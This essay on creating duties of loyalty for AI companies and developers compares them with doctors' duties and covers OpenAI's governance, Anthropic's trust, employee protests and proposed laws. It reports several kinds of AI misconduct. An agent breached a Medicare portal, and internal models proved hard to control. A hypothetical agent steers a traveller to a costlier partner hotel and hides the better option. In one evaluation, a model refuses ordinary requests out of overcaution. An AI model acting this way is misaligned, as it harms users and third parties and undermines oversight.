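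An engineer's success in raising a concern depended largely on how much it threatened the business. On a different project, the same engineer questioned a possible fault in safety simulations for construction cranes. Recent crane accidents had made everyone nervous, so his concern led to a big investigation, which found a data-entry error. Someone who worked for a payday lender and objected to payday lending saw no point in raising it, since the only remedy was to close the company. Between these extremes, some engineers succeeded by making a different argument. One steered a project away from identifying strangers' faces by telling managers that the team was too small for it.

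Engineers with savings or no dependants also found it easier to refuse, while those on American work visas might have to leave the country if they could not quickly find another job. Widder and colleagues' interviews show how agreement can fail to change a product, but the researchers can't say how common any of this is, because the participants were people with a concern who chose to take part.

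In interviews, Griffin and colleagues asked AI developers whether they could pause a project or withdraw part of a system to investigate possible harm. Seventeen said yes, 13 said they could only refer the matter to a manager, and 7 said they could not. Many did not want more authority. Eighteen thought people in their position should be able to raise the matter but not decide it, which is reasonable when withdrawing a system could also hurt people who depend on it.

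One of these developers worked on a model that set credit limits for people with no credit history, and noticed that it lent much less to women than to men. The developer told a manager, who replied that "it is what it is". Although nobody in the account disputes that the pattern looked wrong, neither the developer nor the manager seems to have thought it was their job to correct it.

In a 2023 study, Widder and Nafus interviewed people who build AI from components that others supply, then pass the result on to others again. Griffin and colleagues summarise their conclusion as being that modular work isolates developers from its effects and encourages them to see themselves as one part of a supply chain. For example, the person who trains a general model leaves fairness to whoever adapts it for lending, who in turn leaves it to the bank. Each may sincerely want applicants to be treated fairly.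 This attitude is hard to classify as indifference, disagreement or powerlessness.

The UCL survey contains hints of the same habit. Nearly a quarter of the worries were about how other people would use or misuse AI, and O'Donovan and colleagues see some evidence of a "division of moral labour" in which scientists are responsible for the research while society is responsible for how it is used. This is compatible with two thirds of respondents wanting creators held responsible, because almost everyone on a team of hundreds can think of a colleague who is more responsible than they are.

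Developers also underestimate their power. Griffin and colleagues found that they often regarded choices about data, models and measurements as purely technical, although such choices can determine who gets a loan. *Excuses, excuses*, a later article on developers' professional identity, argues that the marketplace unjustifiably treats developers as central to the business of AI but marginal as moral agents. If developers do not notice that a decision is ethical, they will not raise ethical objections to it, so protecting those who object would solve only part of the problem.

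### The missing staff of leading companies

Few people in these samples are known to work on the most powerful models. Most UCL respondents were academics, and Miklian and Hoelscher surveyed software developers in general. Griffin's 40 interviewees worked in fields including farming, finance and health, and only seven were in the technology industry itself. Most of the fieldwork also took place between 2022 and 2024, when AI could do far less than it can now.

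It is hard to guess how the missing staff would answer. People who join a leading AI company may be more convinced that its work benefits humanity, or more frightened of the consequences, and some are both. Their contracts and shareholdings also give them reasons to keep quiet. The AI Whistleblower Initiative has opened an anonymous survey to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta and plans to publish a report. Because of its name, the group will probably hear more from worried employees than from contented ones, but even a skewed sample would add views that are now missing.

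O'Donovan and colleagues had to collect names from published papers because no list of AI researchers exists. Researchers surveying American doctors can draw a random sample from a national register of nearly all of them, and often get answers from more than half of the sample. AI development has no such register because it has no licences or professional association that most people join, which makes it harder to find out what AI developers believe.

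### How far doctors share an aim

In a survey published in 2013 by Jon Tilburt and colleagues, 78% of the 2,556 American doctors who replied agreed that doctors should be devoted solely to the individual patient's best interests, even if that is expensive. The response rate was 65%. None of the surveys of AI developers found nearly as much agreement on whose interests come first, though none asked such a direct question.

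But 79% of the same doctors agreed that they should follow guidelines that discourage treatments of marginal benefit. At least 57% must therefore have accepted both statements, even though a marginal benefit is still a benefit to the patient who gets it. More than a fifth did not accept that the individual patient is all that counts. Doctors who share an aim can evidently disagree about what it requires, and a single doctor can hold conflicting views about it.

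Doctors' conduct falls further short. Eric Campbell and colleagues reported in 2007 that 96% of the American doctors they surveyed thought doctors should report impaired or incompetent colleagues to the authorities. Of those who had come across such a colleague, 45% had not done so. In a later survey by Lisa Iezzoni and colleagues, about a third did not completely agree that doctors should tell patients about every serious medical error. Fear of lawsuits may explain some of the reluctance to disclose errors, and loyalty probably explains some of the failure to report colleagues. In both cases the patient's interest came second to someone else's, even though medicine has a common aim, a fiduciary tradition and licensing boards.

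Developers and doctors therefore differ less in conscience than Mittelstadt's comparison might suggest. Doctors who stay silent about a dangerous colleague know which duty they are neglecting, and so does everyone they work with. But a developer who lets a biased credit model go ahead can believe that the duty to stop it belonged to the manager, the bank or nobody, and many colleagues would accept that.

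## What AI companies and their employees have done

Some AI companies have named the people they serve in charters or share structures, and their employees have sometimes tried to hold the companies to these commitments. To compare these arrangements with a doctor's duty, it helps to ask who is owed the duty, who can enforce it, what happens after a breach, and whether the duty has ever changed a decision. A doctor owes the duty to the patient, who can sue or complain to a licensing board, and a doctor who breaches it may have to pay damages or may lose their licence.

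### OpenAI's duty to humanity

OpenAI declared in its 2018 charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and promised to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders that could compromise broad benefit. Fiduciary law requires informed consent to any conflict that remains, which humanity has no way to give. OpenAI also made the unusual pledge to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project had suitable values and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

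OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. Humanity can't sue to enforce a charity's purpose, but state attorneys general can. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) said its founders thought a public charity would best serve the mission of making AGI benefit everyone. When the company created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money, it left the charity's board in control and advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". This formally allowed the directors to put humanity's interests ahead of investors' interests.

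### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Senior colleagues had complained to directors about his honesty and his handling of safety, but the board gave the public almost no details. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) recounts that nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor. When executives warned that OpenAI might collapse, Helen Toner, one of the directors, reportedly answered that this could be consistent with the mission. She was arguably right under the charter, but Altman returned within five days and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

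The employees' revolt is hard to interpret. Many thought the board had acted recklessly and owed them an explanation. Employees were also about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, so they would have lost money if the deal had not gone ahead.

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, compare the episode with a dispute at Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Several American states sold their Unilever holdings in protest, and Unilever gave the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, the outcome the directors had wanted to prevent.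 Fried told Gioino that OpenAI's directors similarly "achieved the exact opposite of their mission", because Altman is still in charge while the directors and many of the researchers who worried most about safety have gone.

OpenAI describes Altman's dismissal differently. A law firm that reviewed it for the new board concluded in March 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. If that is right, the episode is little evidence of how directors weigh humanity's interests against those of investors. The board's sanction was still weak, because it could remove Altman from one company but not from the occupation. Microsoft offered jobs to him and to anyone who followed him, whereas a doctor who loses a licence can't keep practising at another hospital. The dismissal could therefore last only if the staff accepted it.

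### The restructuring of 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that the charity would no longer control. It said it needed far more capital than it had once imagined, and that investors at this scale wanted conventional shares. Former employees, legal scholars and AI researchers objected in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, addressed to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. They argued that giving up control would violate the "special fiduciary duty" owed to the charity's beneficiaries, whom they identified as the public, and would weaken the attorneys general's power to protect those beneficiaries.

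OpenAI abandoned that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with both attorneys general. Under the version it completed in October, the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the corporation. The Foundation's safety committee can also veto safety-related decisions. The attorneys general required directors to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security questions. This is a priority rule like the one engineers have, but it covers only those questions.

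Not For Private Gain's *November update* lists what the critics won and lost. The attorneys general can check compliance with 20 requirements, the board must have an independent majority, and the charter's pledge to stop competing with a rival and assist it remains in place. But the charity loses its former right to govern any AGI the company develops.

This is the clearest case in OpenAI's history of a duty to the public changing a major decision. The duty had that effect because two attorneys general had legal power over a charity's assets. Most AI companies were never charities, so attorneys general don't have that power over them.

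Fried doubts that the new arrangement will restrain OpenAI in practice. Nearly every director of the Foundation also sits on the corporation's board, and he says Altman selected its members. He wouldn't be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to relax the terms if its structure gets in the way of a stock market listing. Ebrahim noticed in *Does AI serve society or shareholders* that the company dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement in a tax form released in November 2025. Fried thinks this matters little, because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to attend to safety.

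*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, does not mention a fiduciary duty or repeat the pledge to assist a rival. Altman instead expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. He also warns that the principles may change, and promises to explain when, how and why. That is reasonable for a company facing an unpredictable technology, but a duty that the fiduciary can rewrite gives the beneficiary little protection. *The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026) makes a similar point with the example of a friend who lectures everyone about eating meat, then orders a steak and explains that saving humanity may not require being vegan after all.

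### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, tried to enforce its mission in court. He had put $38 million into the company in its first years, and he accused Sam Altman and his deputy, Greg Brockman, of secretly turning to moneymaking, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He asked for hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to the company's for-profit status. OpenAI called the suit an attempt to slow down a competitor to Musk's own company, xAI.

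In *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies* (2026), Musk's lawyers relied on a California statute that allows suits over the breach of a charitable trust. The statute gives standing to the charity, its directors and officers, the attorney general or somebody the attorney general authorises, and people with a contractual or property interest in the charity's assets, but not to ordinary members of the public. In its reply, OpenAI (2026) pointed out that the court had already refused Musk's request to block the conversion, and that the company had since adopted a substantially different plan.

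On 18 May 2026 the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Its verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day and dismissed his claims. According to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), she said that a substantial amount of evidence supported the finding and that she had been ready to dismiss "on the spot". The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports that Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit.

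The outcome of the case depended on a deadline, so the court never decided whether OpenAI had broken its duty to humanity. The person who came closest to getting a ruling on that question was a billionaire who had a grievance as a donor and also owned a rival company.

### What a public benefit corporation must balance

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has always been a public benefit corporation. Under Delaware law, its directors must balance the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its founding documents. Anthropic's stated benefit is to build and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run.

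The law does not rank these interests. A board can defend delaying a risky model to protect the public, or releasing it after honestly weighing the same risk. In the loan example, the directors of a public benefit corporation would have to consider the rejected applicants as well as profit, but could still choose threshold A.

Only stockholders can sue over the balance. In a listed company they need to hold, alone or together, 2% of the shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. Anthropic listed in November 2026, and its shares closed at $88.91 on the 20th, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). At that price, an investor with about 22,500 shares could bring a claim. A person harmed by the company's product could not bring this claim, however serious the harm, but might be able to sue for negligence or product liability.

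Stockholders may not want to sue on the public's behalf. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's public purpose could lead some investors to value its stock less, which would give them a reason to complain about too much caution rather than too little. The company must report to stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted the public benefit. The report may help a sympathetic investor find evidence, but the statute does not require the company to share it with anyone but stockholders.

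### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

In 2023, Anthropic added a second safeguard by giving a special class of stock to a trust whose trustees would gradually gain the power to elect most of the board. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by outside lawyers who designed the arrangement for the company, explains that the founders expected AI to become immensely powerful before laws and norms caught up with it. The founders also believed that a company must lead commercially to lead on safety. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the design insulates trustees from any financial interest in the company so that they can balance the public's interests with those of stockholders.

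This is a purpose trust, which trustees manage to achieve a purpose rather than to benefit particular people. It therefore has no equivalent of the child who owned the lease in *Keech v. Sandford*, where the English court applied a trustee's duties strictly. Anthropic can enforce the trust, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough, but the trustees are supposed to counterbalance the commercial interests of these same parties. No member of the public could sue the trustees for neglecting humanity.

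Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors after consulting the company. They can ask for any information reasonably appropriate to their purpose, though the company may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidentiality.

Directors appointed by the trustees became a majority of the board in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined, according to Kingston, a business ethics professor who follows the trust. But Popular AI (2026), citing the company's October filing, reports in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. They could not stop a dangerous release themselves, though they could replace the directors who approved it.

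The filing also changed who can restrain the trustees. Under the original design, a large enough majority of stockholders could rewrite the trust without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that the company had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Fried regards this "kill switch" as a strength. He argues that trustees who know investors can remove them will influence the company's direction without going too far, which makes them less likely to provoke a revolt like OpenAI's.

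Since the listing, one share owned jointly by the seven founders has carried 50.1% of the vote on almost everything the trust does not decide (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). If that share counts in a vote to rewrite the trust, outside investors can no longer remove the trustees without the founders' support. That would protect the trust from investors but make it more dependent on the people it oversees. The trust has four trustees and one empty seat. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity.

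The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares, which may reassure people who worry that they will put profit first, but they would still control the joint share afterwards. In June 2026 Fried said that the trust had not yet been tested, and that he would want to see it work for ten or fifteen years before others copied it.

### Employees who protest

Employees don't sit on these boards, but a company can't build AI without them. In April 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google answered that the work was for non-offensive purposes. About a dozen employees resigned. In June, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

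Davis hoped that a professional code would make this kind of collective refusal possible, but the protesters changed Google's decision without a code, a licence or an enforceable duty. They had leverage that Brovont's colleagues in Kansas lacked, because Google depended on engineers whom its rivals were eager to hire. But they could bind only their own employer, and the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including the data company Palantir. By contrast, a doctor who refuses to take part in torture can expect other doctors to consider themselves bound by the same rule.

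Google employees won a ban on weapons work in 2018, but that gain did not last either. In April 2024 the company dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against a cloud computing contract with Israel. It said they had disrupted colleagues and occupied offices, while the organisers said some of those dismissed had only been standing nearby. In February 2025 Google removed the weapons ban from its principles. Two senior executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on national security. That is a serious argument, and some Google employees presumably agree with it. The employees who had won the ban had no way to keep it once the company decided to remove it.

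In February 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The signatories wanted their own employers to hold to the same limits. OpenAI soon reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. Altman said it contained equivalent limits, but critics doubted that the wording would enforce them. The letter is good evidence that developers at rival companies can share a moral position, at least about what to forbid. The 1,300 employees who called in July for tools to slow automated AI development also came from several companies.

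### The right to warn

Employees usually protest only if they know they can speak. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, and had threatened to cancel shares they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's shares and that he was embarrassed by the clause. OpenAI then released former employees from the agreements not to criticise it.

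The next month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, to create an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to support a culture of open criticism. They also asked companies not to retaliate against employees who go public after other channels have failed. They accepted that companies could protect trade secrets. OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate and already had an anonymous hotline for staff.

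The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough because it mostly protects reports of illegal conduct, while many of the risks they feared came from legal conduct. An engineer who thinks a model is too dangerous to release may have no equivalent of the federal staffing rules that Brovont could cite.

California partly filled the gap with SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models that took effect in January 2026. It protects certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates on the company's response to anyone who reports a concern through it. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue.

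The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so a researcher who trains models and notices a danger might not be covered. Catastrophic risk means an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The protection would not cover the engineer who noticed that a credit model lent much less to women, or someone who told a journalist. Devin Kim, the engineer suing xAI, lost his job more than three months before the law took effect.

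On 24 November 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 2026) reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

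OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Neither response gives employees a right to stop anything, though both suggest that managers have heard them. Like the twenty-two doctors who backed Brovont's letter, the staff agree that something is dangerous and depend on the employer they are criticising. It is not yet clear whether their agreement will change what the employer does. Their one advantage over the doctors is that a company loses its lead if its best researchers leave.

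### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

The charters and letters mostly concern humanity or the public in general. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The breach affected people who had no connection with OpenAI. Information Age (2026) reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

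The people who rely on Medicare had not bought anything from OpenAI or agreed to its terms, and many had probably never used its products. They were affected third parties, like the refused loan applicants, and no contract required the company to tell them about the breach. Australia's privacy law requires organisations to report serious data breaches to the regulator and the people affected, but that duty falls on whoever holds the data. Here that was the government, which could not report the breach because it did not know about it.

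Doctors have a clearer obligation. Under professional codes, they should disclose harmful mistakes to the patient, and some places have made disclosure a legal duty. In the Australian state of Victoria, a hospital that seriously harms a patient must apologise and give initial information within 24 hours of identifying the harm, and offer a meeting to explain what happened. The rule applies even if the patient hasn't noticed anything wrong, which is when it matters most, because without it only the hospital would know.

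Some doctors don't fully accept this obligation, but a patient who later discovers a concealed error can complain to a board, and the concealment itself counts against the doctor. The delay over Medicare led instead to a political dispute, in which a government with its own regulators could pressure the company. A small charity or private citizen whose system an agent had entered would have had much less power to demand an answer.

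A company can have good reasons to investigate before announcing anything. Engineers need time to work out what an agent did, and publicity about an open weakness could attract attackers. These reasons justify a short delay in telling the public, but they are much weaker reasons for not telling the system's owner, who may need to fix the weakness.

SB 53 would probably not have helped. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days to California's emergency services office, not to the people affected. An incident in which a company loses control of a model qualifies only if it causes death or injury. An AI company's clearest duty of disclosure in American law therefore covers only harm much more serious than the Medicare breach, whereas a Victorian hospital has a duty to disclose when a single patient is seriously injured.

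### Self-governance by the industry

AI companies have mostly governed themselves through promises, whereas medicine governs itself through bodies that can act against a member who objects. In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum to share research and good practice on safety, but it has no power to stop a member from releasing a model. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks and explain how they assess severe risks.

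Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before it published a safety report on the model. Sixty British politicians later accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google said that it was honouring them and that it had described the first version as experimental. In medicine, a board or a court would settle such a dispute, but here nobody had the authority to overrule the company's interpretation of its own promise.

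Companies can also withdraw a promise. Anthropic committed in its 2023 safety policy to pause training if its models became too capable for its safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause even if other companies did not. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, argued that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop while competitors raced ahead. Kaplan may be right about the effect of one company stopping, and the same reasoning explains why professions bind all their members at once.

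The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, at least applies to several competitors together. On 3 December, the White House said that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

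Outside auditors could provide independent scrutiny that charters and protests have not. Without risking a career at the company, an auditor can report that it ignored its own test results, and can compare what it promised with what it did. Auditors can still fail, as Arthur Andersen did at Enron despite its clear duty to investors. Congress responded to that scandal with binding rules for auditors. The accord is voluntary, however, so a company that dismissed a critical auditor would break a promise to the White House but not necessarily a law.

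The companies must also choose their auditors a month before the government is due to settle the minimum standards, so an auditor may begin work without knowing what counts as a failure. AI auditors will need detailed rules like the accounting rules that financial auditors use to check a company's books. They will also need the right to see internal models and to report what they find to someone other than the company that hired them.

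## Proposals to create duties and sanctions for AI developers

Reformers have proposed two ways to replace AI companies' voluntary promises with binding duties. The first is a duty of loyalty to users, like the one doctors owe patients, which would fall mostly on companies. The second is to make AI development a licensed profession, which would bind individual developers to duties to the public.

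### Balkin's information fiduciaries

Jack Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, argued in the 2010s that companies such as Google and Facebook resemble doctors because people depend on them and give them sensitive information, but cannot see what they do with it. Balkin called them information fiduciaries and proposed that they owe users care, confidentiality and loyalty. These duties would be narrower than a doctor's. A social network could still sell advertising and would not have to look after its users' health, but it could not use what it knew about them to manipulate them.

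In 2016 Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain suggested that Congress protect companies from differing state privacy laws if they accepted the duties. Their example of disloyalty was a map service that routes a driver who is going to the airport past a pancake restaurant because the restaurant paid for the detour.

Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and David Pozen published the best-known objection in 2019. They argued that directors already owe fiduciary duties to the corporation and its shareholders, so a second duty to users would make them serve two parties with often opposing interests. They wrote that a fiduciary with such opposed loyalties "teeters on the edge of contradiction", a line quoted in Kolt's law article *Governing AI Agents* (2026). They thought targeted advertising made the problem worse, because companies that depend on it earn more by collecting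 more data and holding people's attention for longer. This puts the company's interests in conflict with its users' in nearly every product decision. Khan and Pozen also feared that the fiduciary label would make dominant companies look respectable and distract lawmakers from breaking them up.

The shareholder part of this objection is the weaker one. Directors must pursue profit within the law, so if Congress created a duty to users, obeying it would be part of their job. Hospitals and investment firms have shareholders too, but their staff still owe duties to patients and clients. American brokers gave better advice when courts made them fiduciaries, even though they worked on commission for profit-seeking firms.

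The business model is a harder problem. A broker can give up a high-commission product and sell another, but a company that depends on targeted advertising has no other product to sell. A court would have to either forbid much of what the company does or interpret the duty of loyalty so loosely that it changed little.

The problem is smaller where paying customers insist on loyalty. American lawyers can lose the confidentiality of a client's documents by sharing them with an outsider, unless the outsider is acting as the lawyer's agent. Companies that sell software to law firms therefore often agree to act as the firm's agent and to use its data only for the firm's work, as Daniel Greenwood describes in *Loyal Agent Evals* (2026). In April 2026, he checked the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok and found that none accepted a duty of loyalty. Paying for a premium subscription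 generally didn't change this. AI companies could evidently accept such a duty as part of a paid service, but ordinary customers have not yet had the bargaining power to get it.

### A duty of loyalty for AI agents

AI agents make the conflict more serious because they spend the user's money as well as giving advice. *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), gives the example of Amazon's shopping agent, which can also buy from rival websites. Amazon does not tell users how the agent weighs its own products against the alternatives, or whether its advertisers affect the results.

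Genasci Smith and colleagues propose that Congress impose a duty of loyalty on both the company that trains the underlying model and the company that offers the AI agent to users. The software could not bear the duty, because it is not a legal person and has no money to pay damages. They doubt that courts would create the duty without a statute, since the law of agency requires the principal to control what the agent does. Marks is more optimistic about existing law, so a statute would also settle that disagreement.

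Their brief mentions a travel agent that books a dearer hotel affiliated with its maker. With some invented figures, suppose a traveller asks for three nights near a conference at no more than $250 a night. The agent finds an independent hotel with good reviews at $180. It also finds one with worse reviews at $230, which pays the agent's company a 12% commission. It books the second and doesn't mention the first. The traveller spends $150 more than necessary, and the company earns about $83. Each of the four obligations in the brief would apply differently:

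1. The companies must disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent's decisions. They would have to tell the traveller about the commission.
2. They must not let the agent steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially harm the user's interests. This booking breaks the rule, because the traveller paid more for a worse hotel.
3. They may use the data they collect only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else. They could not tell the hotel that this traveller was willing to pay $250.
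4. They must get the user's express consent before certain high-stakes actions, such as financial transactions that are hard to reverse. An ordinary hotel booking would probably not qualify, so the agent could still book without asking.

The second obligation matters most here because a notice about commissions would not have told the traveller that a better hotel existed, and someone who delegates a booking to save time is unlikely to repeat the search. The word "materially" is open to interpretation, though. If the affiliated hotel cost $5 more and had equally good reviews, the company could say that the commission did no real harm. A traditional fiduciary would still have to hand over the commission unless the client had agreed to it.

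The duty would apply only when an agent acts on a user's behalf, and only to the delegated task. The model for this limit is the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, the main American law on private pensions, which makes people fiduciaries only "to the extent" that they perform certain functions. An employer must invest the pension fund for the workers' benefit, but can consider its own finances when deciding how generous a pension to offer. An AI company could likewise pursue profit when setting its subscription price, but not when its agent chooses a hotel for a user. This limit partly answers Khan and Pozen, because it confines the conflict between users and shareholders to certain decisions.

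The same pension law also shows how much such a limit can exclude. In *Pegram v. Herdrich* (2000), a doctor found an inflamed mass in Cynthia Herdrich's abdomen. The doctor worked for a health plan that its physicians owned and that paid them more if they held down costs. Instead of ordering an immediate scan at a local hospital, the doctor made Herdrich wait eight days for one at a plan facility more than 50 miles away, and her appendix burst. Herdrich won $35,000 for malpractice, but the Supreme Court unanimously held that the plan was not acting as a pension-law fiduciary when its doctors made such decisions. The justices feared that a contrary ruling would end profit-making health plans, which Congress had encouraged. A company accused of steering travellers to its partners could make a similar argument, so Congress would need to state that choosing between sellers falls within the duty.

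Senator Mark Warner proposed a narrower rule in June 2026. Under his draft AI AGENT Act, companies that provide agents would register with the FTC, which would publish a list of trusted providers. Their agents could not act for the provider's benefit "to the detriment of the user". The National Institute of Standards and Technology would write technical standards for verifying who an agent represents and what it may do. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that the draft doesn't require providers to follow those standards. In August 2026 the bill was still a discussion draft with an uncertain future in the Senate.

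However the duty is worded, few travellers would sue, because most would never learn about the cheaper hotel and the rest would have lost only $150. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore want companies to report harmful incidents to the FTC, including when an agent books a costly partner hotel. Self-reporting would work for accidents, such as an agent deleting a user's emails. But a company that deliberately programmed its agent to favour partners is unlikely to report itself, so someone else must be able to detect disloyalty.

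### How to detect disloyalty

Kolt doubts that the usual methods of supervising human agents will work on software. A principal can offer a human agent a share of the profits or threaten dismissal, but an AI system has no salary or career to protect. People are too slow to monitor agents that take thousands of actions, and checking each action would waste the time the agent was supposed to save. Other AI systems could monitor the agents, but they may have the same faults. Kolt also notes that AI agents often fail through incompetence. A duty of loyalty would do little to prevent such failures, because an agent that books a hotel for the wrong week has not favoured anyone else over the traveller.

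However, software is in some ways easier to investigate than a human agent, because it can keep a complete record of its actions and researchers can run experiments on it that would be impossible with a person.

Greenwood tried to turn loyalty into something testable. He gave OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, instructions based on a contract that listed its duties and a file that set out what the user had authorised. The file contained a $200 limit on each purchase, for example, and named Apple and Amazon as approved sellers. The model then answered 47 invented requests, 40 from consumers and seven from businesses. Seven automatic checks looked for particular behaviour, and a larger model compared each answer with a description of what a loyal agent should do. These were the main results in April 2026:

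| Test | Requests it applied to | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall judgement, consumer requests | 40 | 33 |
| Overall judgement, business requests | 7 | 7 |
| Gave the user a chance to confirm or correct | 47 | 47 |
| Kept commissions from influencing the advice | 3 | 3 |
| Put a legal requirement before company policy | 3 | 3 |

Greenwood classed all seven failures as excessive caution. When asked what a 2018 Honda Civic was worth, the model replied that it was authorised only to carry out transactions. It refused to recommend a restaurant for the same reason. Giving an agent many warnings about its duties may therefore lead it to avoid disloyalty by doing very little.

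The results provide much less evidence about conflicts of interest, because the test for them applied to only three requests. In one other case, a user asked which project-management tool to sign up for, and a loyal agent was supposed to disclose a referral fee before answering. The model declined to help. The test did not count this request, because the scenario's data did not record that a fee existed. In an earlier version of the software, the test had passed the answer because it detected no payment. Greenwood corrected and reported the error, but any test of this kind can catch a kickback only if somebody has told the tester about the payment.

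A regulator with access to the company's systems could do better by running the same thousand hotel requests twice, once with the commission and once without. If the agent chose the affiliated hotel more often with the commission, the regulator would have strong evidence of steering without having to read the agent's reasoning. Nobody can run this experiment on a doctor who takes gifts from a drug company. Loyalty could therefore be easier to measure in AI agents than in people, if the law gives a regulator or auditor the necessary access.

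### People the agent does not work for

An AI agent can be fully loyal to its user and still harm other people. Kolt imagines an agent running an online shop that charges some customers unfairly high prices or buys from suppliers that do serious environmental damage, which might please the shop's owner. A duty of loyalty would not protect those customers. It might make matters worse, because a company could defend such conduct as service to its user.

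In one of Greenwood's scenarios, a user asked the agent to generate a credit report on a man called John Doe to give to a bank. The model refused on privacy grounds, and the evaluation counted this as a failure. The ideal answer would have avoided misleading the bank, but the scenario left out whether John Doe had agreed. He is an affected third party, like the applicants whom the bank's loan model scores.

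Balkin has suggested that size could reduce this problem, because a company that acts in the interests of all its hundreds of millions of users comes close to acting in the public interest. This argument has some force for a decision such as how to protect a chatbot from hackers, but it fails when users' interests conflict. In Kolt's example, the same company operates a buyer's agent and a seller's agent that are bargaining over a price, so any money the company's loyalty saves the buyer is lost by the seller. Khan and Pozen did not accept Balkin's argument even for social networks.

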